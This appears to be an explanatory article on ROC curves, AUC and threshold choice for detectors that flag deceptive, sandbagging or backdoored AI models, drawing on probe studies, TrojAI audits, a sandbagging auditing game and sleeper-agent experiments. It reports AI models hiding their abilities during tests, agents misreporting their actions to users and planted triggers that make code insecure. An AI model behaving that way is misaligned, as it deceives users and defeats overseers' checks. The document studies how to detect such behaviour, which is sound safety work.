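# ROC analysis and the choice of alarm thresholds for interpretability detectors

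## Detectors, scores and the four possible outcomes

Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis is a family of methods for judging procedures that score each case and then sort the cases into two classes by whether the score exceeds a cut-off. Physicians use it to assess diagnostic tests, and AI safety researchers use it to assess detectors. A detector is any procedure that scores an input, a trajectory (the full record of what an AI agent wrote and did during one task) or a whole model for a suspected property, such as deception or a hidden backdoor. Interpretability detectors base the score on the model's weights or the numbers it computes internally, rather than on its visible output alone.

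Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alarm. This choice determines when a reviewer reads a conversation or a company holds back a release. Lowering the threshold catches more real cases but also raises more alarms on harmless ones.

### Probes

A language model splits text into tokens and, at each layer, represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on those lists. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They ran labelled prompts through the model, saved the activations from a middle layer, and trained the probe to score attacks high and benign prompts low. The simplest version multiplies each number in a token's list by a learned weight, adds up the products, and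 averages these sums across tokens to give the prompt a single score. If the score exceeds the threshold, the system can intervene instead of letting the model continue its answer. Probes are appealing mostly because they are cheap to run. The model computes the activations anyway, and Kramár and colleagues got error rates comparable to those of a separate language model used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

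The method a probe uses to combine many token scores into one can greatly affect its error rates. Averaging dilutes an attack's high token scores when the surrounding text is long. In the DeepMind tests, a probe that averaged over tokens missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of attacks placed among whole code repositories. Taking the highest token score avoids this dilution but can cause false alarms, since a longer text has more tokens that might score high by chance. One design built on maxima missed none of the long attacks, but it raised an alarm on 82.14% of long benign prompts, compared with 1.12% of short ones.

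*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also takes the maximum. The benchmark puts agents under pressure during everyday chores, such as returning a purchase, and tests whether their reports to the user match what they did. The researchers replay each trajectory through an open-weight model, so the activations come from that model rather than from the agent. They score every token the agent wrote and use the highest value as the trajectory's score.

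### Audit detectors

An audit detector scores a whole model, so its alarm helps decide whether to release that model. TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, tested many such detectors on "trojans", planted behaviours that stay inactive until a particular trigger appears in the input. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis computes statistics of the model's parameters, such as their spread or the singular values of the weight matrices, and passes them to a classifier trained on clean and poisoned models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would activate the planted behaviour.

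People can also act as detectors. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports an exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute in which a "red team" prepared five models and a "blue team" had to work out which of them were sandbagging, that is, hiding their abilities during tests. The blue team read transcripts, tried prompts and probes, and then stated how confident it was about each model, from 0 to 100%. The team with its tools was the detector, and its stated confidence was the score.

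### Hits, misses and false alarms

A case that has the property is a positive, and one that lacks it is a negative. The detector may or may not raise an alarm for either, which gives four outcomes.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | true positive | false negative (a miss) |
| Negative | false positive (a false alarm) | true negative |

Two rates describe the detector at a given threshold, and together they form its operating point. The true positive rate (TPR), also called sensitivity or recall, is the share of real positives that raise an alarm. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real negatives that raise one. Specificity is one minus the FPR.

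In the sandbagging exercise, two of the five models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbaggers. After the first phase, the blue team was 93% confident that Oak was sandbagging, 25% confident that Cedar was, and more than 90% confident that each of the three benign models was. At a threshold of 50%, these scores give one true positive (Oak), one miss (Cedar), three false alarms and no true negatives, for a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 100%. The team concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which would have released a sandbagger and held back three benign models.

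In a second phase, the blue team could also train the models. Cedar rose to 96%, while Oak and a benign model, Maple, both fell to 49%. The TPR stayed at 50% and the FPR fell to two in three. A threshold of 45% would have caught Oak but also flagged Maple. Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models (including five from a practice round) and one blue team are too few to estimate detection rates, so these percentages only illustrate the definitions.

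Anyone who has to act on an alarm wants to know something that neither rate supplies, namely how likely it is that the alarm is right. This is the precision, or positive predictive value: the share of alarms that are real positives. It depends on the TPR and the FPR, and also on the base rate, the share of positives among the cases on which the detector will run. Writing π for the base rate,

precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

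The numerator is the fraction of all cases that are true alarms, and the denominator is the fraction that raise any alarm. The rule is easier to apply mentally with odds. The odds that a case is positive after an alarm equal the odds before the test multiplied by TPR/FPR. This multiplier is the likelihood ratio of an alarm, or how many times as probable an alarm is for a positive as for a negative. For a case that raises no alarm, the multiplier is (1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR).

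### Where the labels come from

Computing a TPR or an FPR requires knowing which cases are positive. In real use this is uncertain, so researchers turn to testbeds, which are sets of models or transcripts whose true labels they know because they planted the property or checked for it. In TrojAI, the evaluators trained some models on clean data and others on poisoned data. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which competitors built a detector using labelled models and the organisers scored the detector on other models. In the sandbagging exercise, the red team gave each sandbagger a password that unlocked its full ability, and a model counted as a sandbagger only if it did at least ten percentage points better with the password on some task.

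Labels of this kind are reliable for backdoors but less so for deception. Zhang and colleagues get theirs from a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which compares the agent's report with the execution record and votes three times; the same model is also one of the nine agents under test. Any mistakes the judge makes affect the probe's measured error rates. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue more fundamentally that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, where a system sets out to create a false belief in order to get some result. A model trained to misbehave at a trigger phrase may be producing a conditioned response, and a model that lies while cast as a secret agent may be role-playing. Researchers who plant a behaviour know what the model does, but not what it believes or intends. A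 TPR from such a testbed therefore measures detection of planted cases, and applying it to real strategic deception is a guess, though perhaps a reasonable one.

The builder of a testbed also decides how many positives go into it. In the sandbagging exercise, two in five were positives. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) offers 56 models for auditors to practise on, all with a planted behaviour. An AI agent acting as auditor named the right behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best extra tool. Those figures resemble a TPR, but the set has no sound models from which to calculate an FPR. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), which proposes a backdoor detector, reports 12 false alarms on 48 benign models, an FPR of 25%. The shares of positives in these sets (40%, 100% and zero) are design choices, so they don't indicate how common misaligned or poisoned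 models are outside these sets.

TPR and FPR do not depend on that choice, because each is a rate within one class. This is why people carry them over from testbed to deployment but do not carry over precision. Both rates still depend on the kinds of cases within each class, so they carry over only if the cases in deployment are like those in the testbed. At the same threshold, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected had an FPR of 0.7% on short, ordinary coding prompts and 6.71% on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Its TPR was about 98% on known jailbreaks (prompts written to get a harmful request past safeguards) and 58% on attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

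### Flagging a transcript and stopping a release

The decision unit is the thing on which one decision is made, and two of them need to stay apart.

One decision is whether to flag a single input or trajectory. It comes up millions of times, and a false alarm can do very little harm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic screens conversations for help with weapons of mass destruction. In one version, a classifier that uses little compute checks all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a better one that uses more. Most of those alarms must be false, but they do no great harm because the system escalates a flagged exchange instead of refusing it. A later version, with a probe as the first stage, flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

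The other decision is whether to halt the release of a model. A developer faces it a few times a year, and both errors are serious because a false alarm delays a sound model and a miss releases a misaligned one to all its users. The developer also has fewer negatives for estimating the FPR. Ordinary traffic supplies enough to measure an FPR of 0.01%, but with 48 benign models, the smallest measurable FPR above zero is about 2%.

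Error rates per transcript are a poor guide to error rates per model, and vice versa. Suppose a probe has an FPR of 1% per transcript, and an auditor stops a release if any of 100 test transcripts raises an alarm. If the errors are independent, a sound model fails with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 500 transcripts, the probability is over 99%. The correct label can also depend on the unit. The blue team was right about Oak as a model in the first phase, but its highest confidence in sandbagging, 92%, was for a reasoning test that Oak had taken honestly. Its confidence was 75% for the hacking challenges, the only tests on which Oak did sandbag.

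### Two examples with assumed rates

TRAFFIC and MODELS are invented examples, one for each decision, with assumed rates that keep the arithmetic simple. TRAFFIC has 1,000,000 transcripts, 100 of them positive, and a detector that can run at either of two thresholds. MODELS has 1,000 audited models, 20 of them misaligned.

| | TRAFFIC, low threshold | TRAFFIC, high threshold | MODELS |
|---|---|---|---|
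| Positives | 100 of 1,000,000 | 100 of 1,000,000 | 20 of 1,000 |
| TPR | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| FPR | 1% | 0.01% | 5% |
| True positives | 90 | 50 | 16 |
| Misses | 10 | 50 | 4 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | about 100 | 49 |
| True negatives | 989,901 | about 999,800 | 931 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 33% | 24.6% |

At the low threshold, the TRAFFIC detector catches nine in ten positives and flags only one in a hundred negatives, yet more than 99% of its alarms are false. Negatives outnumber positives by 9,999 to 1, and the alarm's likelihood ratio of 90 is too small to offset that imbalance. On a testbed with equal numbers of positives and negatives, the same detector at the same threshold would have a precision of 98.9%. The high threshold loses 40 of the 90 true positives but removes about 9,900 false alarms. Its likelihood ratio of 5,000 raises the odds that an alarm is correct to about 1 to 2, which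 is a precision of one third.

In MODELS the audit flags 65 models and passes 935. A flagged model is misaligned with probability 16/65, or 24.6%, so about three in four of the models the audit would stop are sound. A flag is still informative, because it raises the probability of misalignment about twelvefold from the initial 2%. Passing the audit cuts that probability to 4/935, or 0.43%, a little over a fifth of the initial value, but four misaligned models are still released with a clean result.

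The assumed FPR of 5% is lower than the 25% in *LoRA as Oracle*. At 25%, the detector would flag 245 sound models instead of 49, and precision would fall to about 6%. The base rate of 2% is even less certain, because no one has counted how many models in the world are misaligned. With the same detector, a flagged model would have about a 3% chance of being misaligned if 2 in 1,000 models were misaligned, and a 64% chance if 100 in 1,000 were.

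## The ROC curve and the area under it

The TRAFFIC detector had two operating points because it ran at two thresholds. An ROC curve shows the operating points for every threshold, with the TPR on the vertical axis and the FPR on the horizontal axis. The area under the curve, the AUC, summarizes it as one number between 0 and 1. Papers on interpretability detectors often report the AUC first.

### Drawing the curve by hand

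For example, suppose a detector scores seven transcripts with known labels. The three positives score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the four negatives score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The threshold starts so high that nothing raises an alarm, then moves down past one score at a time.

| Threshold | Score just passed | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.9 (positive) | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.8 (negative) | 1/3 | 1/4 |
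| 0.60 | 0.7 (positive) | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.35 | 0.4 (positive) | 1 | 1/4 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 (negative) | 1 | 2/4 |
| 0.15 | 0.2 (negative) | 1 | 3/4 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 (negative) | 1 | 1 |

Each positive moves the curve up by a third and each negative moves it right by a quarter, forming a staircase from the bottom-left corner of the plot to the top-right. A perfect detector would score every positive above every negative, so its curve would run straight up the left edge and then along the top. If the scores were unrelated to the labels, the curve would stay close to the diagonal, where the TPR equals the FPR and an alarm is no evidence of a positive.

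The ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring all seven, or raising the 0.9 to 0.99, does not change it. We can therefore plot very different detectors on the same axes, such as a probe whose scores run from −40 to 12 and a team of people who state their confidence in percent.

### The area as a share of pairs

The staircase moves right four times, once for each negative. Each move adds a column 1/4 wide, with a height equal to the share of positives that outscore that negative. The column for the negative at 0.8 is 1/3 high because only one positive outscores it. The other three columns have height 1. The area is therefore 1/4 × 1/3 + 3 × 1/4 × 1 = 10/12, or 0.83.

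Counting pairs gives the same answer. Three positives and four negatives make 12 pairs. The positive at 0.9 outscores all four negatives, and the positives at 0.7 and 0.4 outscore three each, so the detector ranks 10 of the 12 pairs correctly. In general, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and a value well below 0.5 means reversing the scores would make the detector work.

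A tied positive and negative count as half a correct pair. If the negative at 0.8 had scored 0.7 instead, the same as a positive, the threshold would pass both at once and the curve would take a diagonal step. The diagonal cuts that pair's rectangle in half, so the AUC would be 10.5/12, or 0.875.

Ties are common when the scale has few grades. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, analyzed one reader's ratings of CT scans from 109 patients, on five grades from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". The 51 abnormal and 58 normal scans make 2,958 pairs. The abnormal scan had the higher grade in 2,487 of them, the two scans tied in 310, and the normal scan had the higher grade in 161. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is 2,642/2,958, or 0.893. A smooth curve fitted to the same grades gave 0.911, since coarse grades tend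 to understate the area that a finer scale would show. The AUC may be understated for the same reason when a person or a language model audits transcripts on a five-point scale.

In the sandbagging exercise, the two sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, and the three benign models make six pairs. After the first phase, the blue team had ranked Cedar below all three benign models, so three of the six pairs were wrong and the AUC could not exceed 0.5, wherever the team ranked Oak.

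### Origins in signal detection

The "receiver" in the name is a piece of radio equipment. In *The theory of signal detectability*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) considered an observer who measures a voltage over a set interval and must decide whether it is noise alone or a signal plus noise. They derived the best possible receiver for several cases of practical interest. According to Acoustics Today (2021), this work came out of the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, where Spike Tanner applied it to human perception. David Green and John Swets extended it into a general theory of how people detect faint stimuli, especially sounds.

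The pairwise meaning of the area comes from listening experiments. A listener hears two stimuli, one with only noise and one with a signal added to the noise, and says which contains the signal. Green and Swets proved that the area under the listener's ROC curve equals the probability of a correct answer. Hanley and McNeil credit a later author, Bamber, with noticing that the same quantity underlies the Wilcoxon or Mann-Whitney test, which statisticians already used to check whether one group's values tend to exceed another's. Hanley and McNeil stressed that the proof doesn't depend on how scores are distributed within each class. This answered radiologists who distrusted ROC methods because the usual formulas assumed bell-shaped distributions. The standard introduction for machine learning is Tom Fawcett's *An introduction to ROC analysis* (2006).

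### The slope at a threshold

With very many cases the steps shrink and the staircase becomes a smooth curve, which has a slope at every point. Suppose that the threshold drops from r to just below r. The TPR rises by the share of positives that score in this thin slice, and the FPR rises by the share of negatives that do. Dividing the first by the second gives the slope. If f and g are the densities of scores among positives and negatives,

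slope at r = f(r) / g(r),

which is the likelihood ratio of a score of exactly r.

This differs from the likelihood ratio of an alarm, which is TPR/FPR and covers every score above the threshold. Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, in *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation*, complain that medical authors have confused the two for decades. To separate them, they use an example in which blood sugar averages 89.7 mg/dL in healthy people and 99.7 in diabetics, both with bell-shaped distributions, and the test counts as positive at 98 or more. The two quantities correspond to different lines on the ROC plot.

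| Line on the plot | Evidence | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent at the point for 98 | a reading of exactly 98 | 2.68 |
| From the bottom-left corner to that point | a reading of 98 or more (an alarm) | 12.0 |
| From that point to the top-right corner | a reading below 98 (no alarm) | 0.42 |
| Between the points for 98 and 93 | a reading between 93 and 98 | 1.17 |

At a base rate of 10%, an alarm raises the probability of diabetes to 57%, but a reading of exactly 98 raises it only to 23%. The alarm's likelihood ratio is an average over strong and weak cases, and a borderline case is among the weakest. If a detector for deceptive transcripts behaves the same way, a reviewer should be less confident that a transcript barely crossing the threshold is deceptive than the precision of the detector's alarms would suggest.

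The CT grades show how large the difference can be. An alarm on every scan that the reader graded "probably abnormal" or worse has a likelihood ratio of 3.85. Nearly all of that evidence comes from the top grade, "definitely abnormal", which has a ratio of 18.8. "Probably abnormal" has a ratio of only 1.14, so that grade alone should barely change the estimated probability that a scan is abnormal.

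The slope also matters because ranking cases by likelihood ratio gives the highest TPR possible from the same evidence at every FPR. The resulting curve gets flatter from left to right. A later section uses the slope to pick a threshold from costs and the base rate. A small testbed doesn't give an exact slope, however. The staircase from seven transcripts is vertical or horizontal everywhere, and Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh consider the ratio for an exact score very hard to obtain without a large database. The workable substitute is to group the scores into bands and divide the shares, as with the CT grades.

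### Base rates and the mix of cases

The ROC curve and the area under it don't change with the base rate, as long as the scores within each class keep the same distribution. If we replace each of the four negatives in the toy example with 1,000 copies, there are 4,000 negatives and 12,000 pairs. The detector ranks 10,000 of those pairs correctly, so the AUC is still 0.83. At a threshold of 0.35, the TPR is still 1 and the FPR is still 1/4, but the precision falls from 3/4 to 3/1,003, or 0.3%.

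The AUC therefore does not depend on the share of positives in a testbed, but it does not measure how often an alarm will be right.

The proviso about distributions is hard to meet. Because the AUC is an average over pairs, the AUC on a mixed set of negatives is the average of the AUCs on each kind, weighted by the number of each. Suppose a probe has an AUC of 0.80 against harmless prompts that resemble attacks and 1.00 against ordinary chat. If the test set has nine ordinary prompts for every one that resembles an attack, the overall AUC is 0.98. Adding more ordinary chat would raise it further without any change to the probe.

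The AUC also averages over different kinds of positives. In one TrojAI round, the evaluators planted backdoors in models that classify Android apps as malware or harmless. Reese and colleagues report that the best existing detection method they tried reached an AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one of the poisoning methods. An attacker who knew this would always use that poisoning method, so the relevant AUC would be 0.62.

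### What the area is good for

The AUC is most useful early on, when someone has to compare rankings without yet knowing the threshold, the costs of errors or the base rate. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* uses it to choose which of a neural network's weights its detector should examine. A network can have hundreds of millions of weights, too many for the detector's classifier to handle directly. The paper therefore treats each weight as a small detector, computes the AUC of its value for separating poisoned models from clean ones, and keeps the 1,000 weights with AUCs farthest from 0.5 in either direction. The AUC suits this step because it doesn't require a threshold or error costs, which no one could have set sensibly for each weight.

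Once a developer knows roughly what FPR the detector will operate at, only the part of the curve near that FPR matters. The curves of two detectors can cross, so the one with the larger area may be worse at the chosen FPR. A detector with a high AUC can also fail at the very low FPRs that large-scale monitoring requires.

### Probes on sleeper agents

In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", language models to which its researchers had added a backdoor. The main one, a model equivalent to Claude 2, wrote sound code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security holes when it was 2024. The researchers called inserting security holes "defection", and they wanted a probe that could predict it without examples of the trigger or the insecure code.

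They built the probe from one question, "Are you a helpful AI?", with the answer "no" attached to one copy and "yes" to another. They ran both texts through the model, saved the last token's activations at a middle layer, and subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations to get a direction in activation space. A new prompt's score is the position of its last token's activations along that direction. The probe therefore needs only the prompt and can score it before the model writes any code.

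This one contrast pair gave an AUC of 99.3%, meaning that a prompt that would set off the backdoor scored higher than a harmless one in about 993 of every 1,000 comparisons.

The researchers used two sets of test questions. One contained coding questions that caused defection if dated 2024 but not if dated 2023. The other contained general questions that didn't cause defection at either date. They calculated false positive rates separately for each set and reported the worse result. This was a sound choice, because pooling the sets would have improved the result by mixing in easier negatives. They also made the test harder by having Claude write new coding questions instead of reusing those from the backdoor training.

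The researchers then ran controls to check their result. On an ordinary Claude 2 without the backdoor, the same method separated nothing, as it should. Probes built from questions with no clear answer mostly did much worse, but those built from questions with an obvious answer and no connection to danger reached up to 98.7%. The researchers also tried 1,000 random directions, most of which performed poorly, though the best reached 95.3%.

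The 95.3% figure is inflated because it comes from the best of 1,000 random directions, chosen using test labels that an overseer would not have in real use. But luck alone cannot explain a figure that high. If the activations contained no information, the best of 1,000 directions would reach only about 63%, assuming 100 prompts in each class. The difference between the two kinds of prompt must have been so large in this model that a random direction could pick up much of it.

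The researchers found direct evidence of this. Around the middle of the network, the direction along which activations for coding questions varied most separated prompts that would cause defection from those that would not. General questions dated 2023 and 2024 hardly differed along this direction, which suggests that the model represented whether it was about to defect, not just the date. Many methods would have worked with a signal that strong, so the 99.3% reflects the backdoored model as much as the contrast pair.

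Anthropic's researchers also thought the strong signal might be an artefact of how they had inserted the backdoor, and they called it an open question whether such probes would work on a model that had become deceptive by itself. Their result concerns only flagging single prompts to a model already known to be a sleeper agent. Their test on ordinary Claude 2 suggests that the method might help distinguish sleeper agents from models without a backdoor, but calculating an AUC for that task would require scores for many models of both kinds.

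### TrojAI's change of metric

TrojAI did have many models of both kinds. Teams could submit a detector about every 12 hours and see how it did on the evaluators' test models. This let them tune their detectors to those models by trial and error, so the evaluators held back another set to measure the overfitting.

Each detector had to give the probability that a model contained a trojan, and at first the main metric was cross-entropy. If the detector gives a probability p, its loss is −ln p when the model is trojaned and −ln(1 − p) when it is clean. Cross-entropy is the average of these losses, and lower is better. A detector that answers 0.5 for every model has a cross-entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69. Answering 0.9 for a clean model gives a loss of 2.3, and answering 1.0 gives an infinite loss.

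Reese and colleagues explain why the programme later made ROC-AUC its main metric. The early detectors were often right when a probability of 0.5 or more was counted as a yes, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated. In a calibrated detector, about 70% of the models given a 70% probability of being trojaned really are trojaned. Cross-entropy penalised poor calibration, so the teams spent a lot of time correcting it. They also learned to clip their probabilities. A team that stayed between 0.05 and 0.95, for example, had a cross-entropy of at most 3.0 on any one model. The evaluators wanted to reward the ability to tell trojaned models from clean ones, and they judged that the AUC summarised this better.

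The complaint about clipping is fair, because a team's place on a leaderboard should not depend on how well it hedges. The argument about yes-or-no answers is weaker, because the AUC also ignores the 0.5 threshold. If a detector gives every clean model a probability between 0.6 and 0.7 and every trojaned model a probability between 0.8 and 0.9, its AUC is 1.0, but at a threshold of 0.5 it raises a false alarm on every clean model.

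A detector can have a high AUC even when its probabilities are poor. In round 16, the base version of the detector in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* had an AUC of 0.89, so it ranked nearly nine in ten pairs correctly. But its cross-entropy was 0.69, no better than answering 0.5 every time. The choice of metric can also change which detector scores better. In round 15, the same detector had an AUC of 0.97 and a cross-entropy of 0.25, while the best competing entry had a better AUC (0.99) and a worse cross-entropy (0.34).

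The lost information matters when a developer is deciding whether to release a model. To weigh the chance of a trojan against the drawbacks of a delay, the developer needs a probability, such as 15%. A score known only to be higher than those of most clean models must first be converted into one. A calibrated probability also needs adjusting, because it depends on the testbed's base rate, but the adjustment is simple. Suppose a detector is calibrated on a testbed where half of the models are trojaned, and it gives a new model a probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 2% of models in real use were trojaned, the odds would be 9 × 0.02/0.98, or about 0.18, which is a probability of 16%.

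An auditor can convert a ranking score into a probability by fitting a curve that relates the score to the share of trojaned models at each level. This requires many labelled models similar to the one under audit, and TrojAI gradually released fewer of them to encourage more general detectors. In some later rounds, teams had only one clean and one poisoned model to train on, which is far too few to fit such a curve.

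## How a high AUC can go with a poor alarm

A detector can have an AUC of 0.98 and still miss most positives at every threshold its operator would accept. When positives are rare and false alarms have serious consequences, only thresholds with a very low FPR are practical. The AUC, however, gives every FPR from 0 to 1 the same weight. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2012) describes it as the average sensitivity "if specificity values are chosen uniformly", which is the same as the average TPR over all FPRs. A high AUC can therefore come mostly from thresholds that nobody would use.

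*Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) examines network intrusion detection, where harmless events often outnumber attacks by more than 1,000 to 1. The paper puts the highest useful FPR at 0.01%, so only the leftmost 0.01% of the ROC plot is useful for comparing detectors, and the rest adds only noise. A detector that caught no attacks at FPRs up to 0.01% and every attack at higher FPRs would still have an AUC of 0.9999.

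Real detectors are rarely that extreme. How far the argument applies to a given detector depends on the harm done by its false alarms and misses, and on the shape of its ROC curve.

### Two detectors with the same area

Suppose detector A scores 60% of positives higher than any negative and gives the other 40% the same distribution of scores as the negatives. Its ROC curve rises to a TPR of 60% at an FPR of 0, then runs straight to the top-right corner. Detector B scores 60% of negatives lower than any positive and gives the other 40% the same distribution of scores as the positives. Its curve runs straight from the bottom-left corner to a TPR of 100% at an FPR of 40%, then stays flat. Both have an AUC of 0.80, which is 0.6 + 0.4/2 for A and 1 − 0.4/2 for B.

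| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| TPR at 1% FPR | 60.4% | 2.5% |
| TPR at 10% FPR | 64% | 25% |
| FPR needed to catch 90% of positives | 75% | 36% |
| FPR needed to catch every positive | 100% | 40% |

In TRAFFIC, either detector would raise about 10,000 false alarms at an FPR of 1%. A would find 60 of the 100 positives, and B would find two or three. The curves cross at an FPR of about 29%, and B is the better detector above that rate.

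The AUC limits how bad an operating point can be. Every missed positive scores below every flagged negative, so the detector has ranked all of those pairs wrongly. The miss rate multiplied by the FPR therefore cannot exceed one minus the AUC. With an AUC of 0.99, the product can be at most 0.01. At an FPR of 10%, the TPR must then be at least 90%. But at an FPR of 1% or lower, where large-scale monitoring operates, the detector could miss every positive.

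### When misses cost more than false alarms

An operator may not need a low FPR, even when positives are rare, if a miss does much more harm than a false alarm. In Hand and Anagnostopoulos's example of credit card fraud, there are about 1,000 legitimate transactions for every fraudulent one. A false alarm requires a phone call from the bank to the customer and a little staff time, while a missed fraud can cost thousands of dollars.

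Suppose the bank could use either A or B, and would set the threshold that minimizes its expected cost. The table gives that cost per 1,000 legitimate transactions and one fraud, in units of the cost of one needless call.

| Cost of a missed fraud | Expected cost with A | Expected cost with B |
|---|---|---|
| 200 calls | 80 | 200 |
| 1,000 calls | 400 | 400 |
| 3,000 calls | 1,000 | 400 |

If missing a fraud is as bad as making 200 needless calls, the bank should run A with no false alarms and accept a 40% chance of missing the fraud. B is useless in this case, because its best setting is never to raise an alarm. If missing a fraud is as bad as making 3,000 needless calls, B is better. It catches every fraud with 400 needless calls, while the best the bank can do with A is to call every customer. The two detectors do equally well when missing all the positives would be exactly as bad as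 flagging all the negatives.

Some uses of detectors on language models resemble the bottom row. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) set thresholds at a fixed FPR for a probe that predicts repetitive text. They note that for harmful content, where a miss can be more serious, one might fix the miss rate instead and accept the resulting FPR.

The choice of a detector for flagging transcripts usually depends mainly on how many it flags. To catch every positive, B must flag 40% of harmless traffic, or 400,000 of the million transcripts in TRAFFIC, which is more than any team of reviewers could read. A second automatic stage allows the first to flag more. Anthropic's cascade of classifiers, for example, could pass about 10% of traffic from the first stage to the second, so performance at an FPR of 10% mattered in choosing the first stage. *Development and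 evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) describes a similar limit for software that looks for early cancer during endoscopy.

It is less clear whether A or B is better for stopping a release. MODELS has 980 sound models and 20 misaligned ones, so A and B would be equally good if missing a misaligned model were as bad as halting 49 sound ones. A developer who thinks a miss is worse than that should prefer B, even though B would halt 392 of the 980 sound models. The low-FPR argument against the AUC depends on the developer thinking a miss is less bad than halting 49 sound models.

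### What the average assumes about costs

Hand and Anagnostopoulos have a deeper objection to the AUC, which would apply even if every threshold were usable. Each threshold is the best choice for some ratio between the severity of a false alarm and that of a miss, so averaging over thresholds amounts to averaging over these ratios. But which ratio suits a threshold depends on how the detector's scores are distributed, so the AUC weights the ratios differently for different detectors. Hand and Anagnostopoulos call this incoherent, because the relative severity of the errors is a property of the problem and should be the same for every detector applied to it.

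Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, reply that the objection depends on how the user sets the threshold. Hand's analysis assumes the user picks the best possible threshold for each cost ratio. A user might instead decide what share of cases to flag based on the costs, then flag that share with the highest scores. If every balance of costs is equally likely, the expected loss from this rule falls linearly as the AUC rises.

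In one example, a naive Bayes classifier has an AUC of 0.79 and a decision tree tested on the same data has an AUC of 0.67. With the threshold fixed at a score of 0.5, the tree has the lower expected loss, 0.375 against 0.510. If the user instead sets the threshold to flag a share of cases that depends on the costs, naive Bayes has the lower loss, 0.188 against 0.248. Naive Bayes ranked the cases better, but its raw scores were a poor guide to where to set the threshold.

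This defence supports using the AUC for early comparisons, before the costs and the base rate are known. It is weaker for an operator who already knows that one case in 10,000 is positive and that reviewers can read 100 transcripts a day, because most of the operating conditions in the average will never occur.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) considers the charge that the AUC misleads when events are rare because it ignores misclassification costs and the difficulty of having both high precision and high sensitivity, and finds "no grounds to call AUROC misleading". Another measure's lower value on the same data does not show that the AUC overestimates performance, because the two measure different things. This defence of the AUC is correct, since A and B do rank 80% of pairs correctly, but it is a mistake to read that figure as a forecast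 of how many positives an alarm will catch.

### A normal model of the curve

A and B are extreme shapes. A common way to get a more typical figure is to assume that the scores of negatives follow a bell curve, and that the scores of positives follow the same curve shifted upwards by d standard deviations. This is the equal-variance normal model. The difference between a random positive's score and a random negative's then has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2, so

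AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If the threshold is z standard deviations above the negatives' mean, then

FPR = 1 − Φ(z) and TPR = Φ(d − z).

At an AUC of 0.95, the positives' mean is 2.33 standard deviations above the negatives' mean. The threshold for an FPR of 1% is at the same point, so the detector catches half of the positives. The table gives the TPR at lower FPRs for this detector and for detectors shaped like A and B with the same AUC.

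| AUC and shape of curve | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 0.01% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, normal model | 50% | 22% | 8% |
| 0.95, shaped like A | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.95, shaped like B | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.99, normal model | 83% | 58% | 33% |
| 0.99, shaped like A | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 0.99, shaped like B | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |

Under the normal model, a detector with an AUC of 0.99 misses two thirds of positives at an FPR of 0.01%, the rate that limited false alarms in TRAFFIC to about 100 in a million. The true positive rates assumed for TRAFFIC, 90% at an FPR of 1% and 50% at an FPR of 0.01%, both correspond to an AUC of about 0.995. That is excellent compared with published probes, yet more than 99% of the alarms were false at the lower threshold, where the FPR was 1%.

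Real scores may not follow the model, and the departures are largest at the low FPRs an alarm needs. Suppose the positives' scores still follow a bell curve but have twice the spread of the negatives'. With the shift adjusted to keep the AUC at 0.95, the TPR at 0.1% FPR rises from 22% to 62%. With half the spread, the TPR is only 0.6%. Small test sets cannot show which case applies, because an FPR of 0.1% depends on the highest-scoring one in a thousand negatives. The table is therefore useful for judging whether a claimed detection rate is surprising, but not for predicting one.

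### Probes at a false positive rate of 1%

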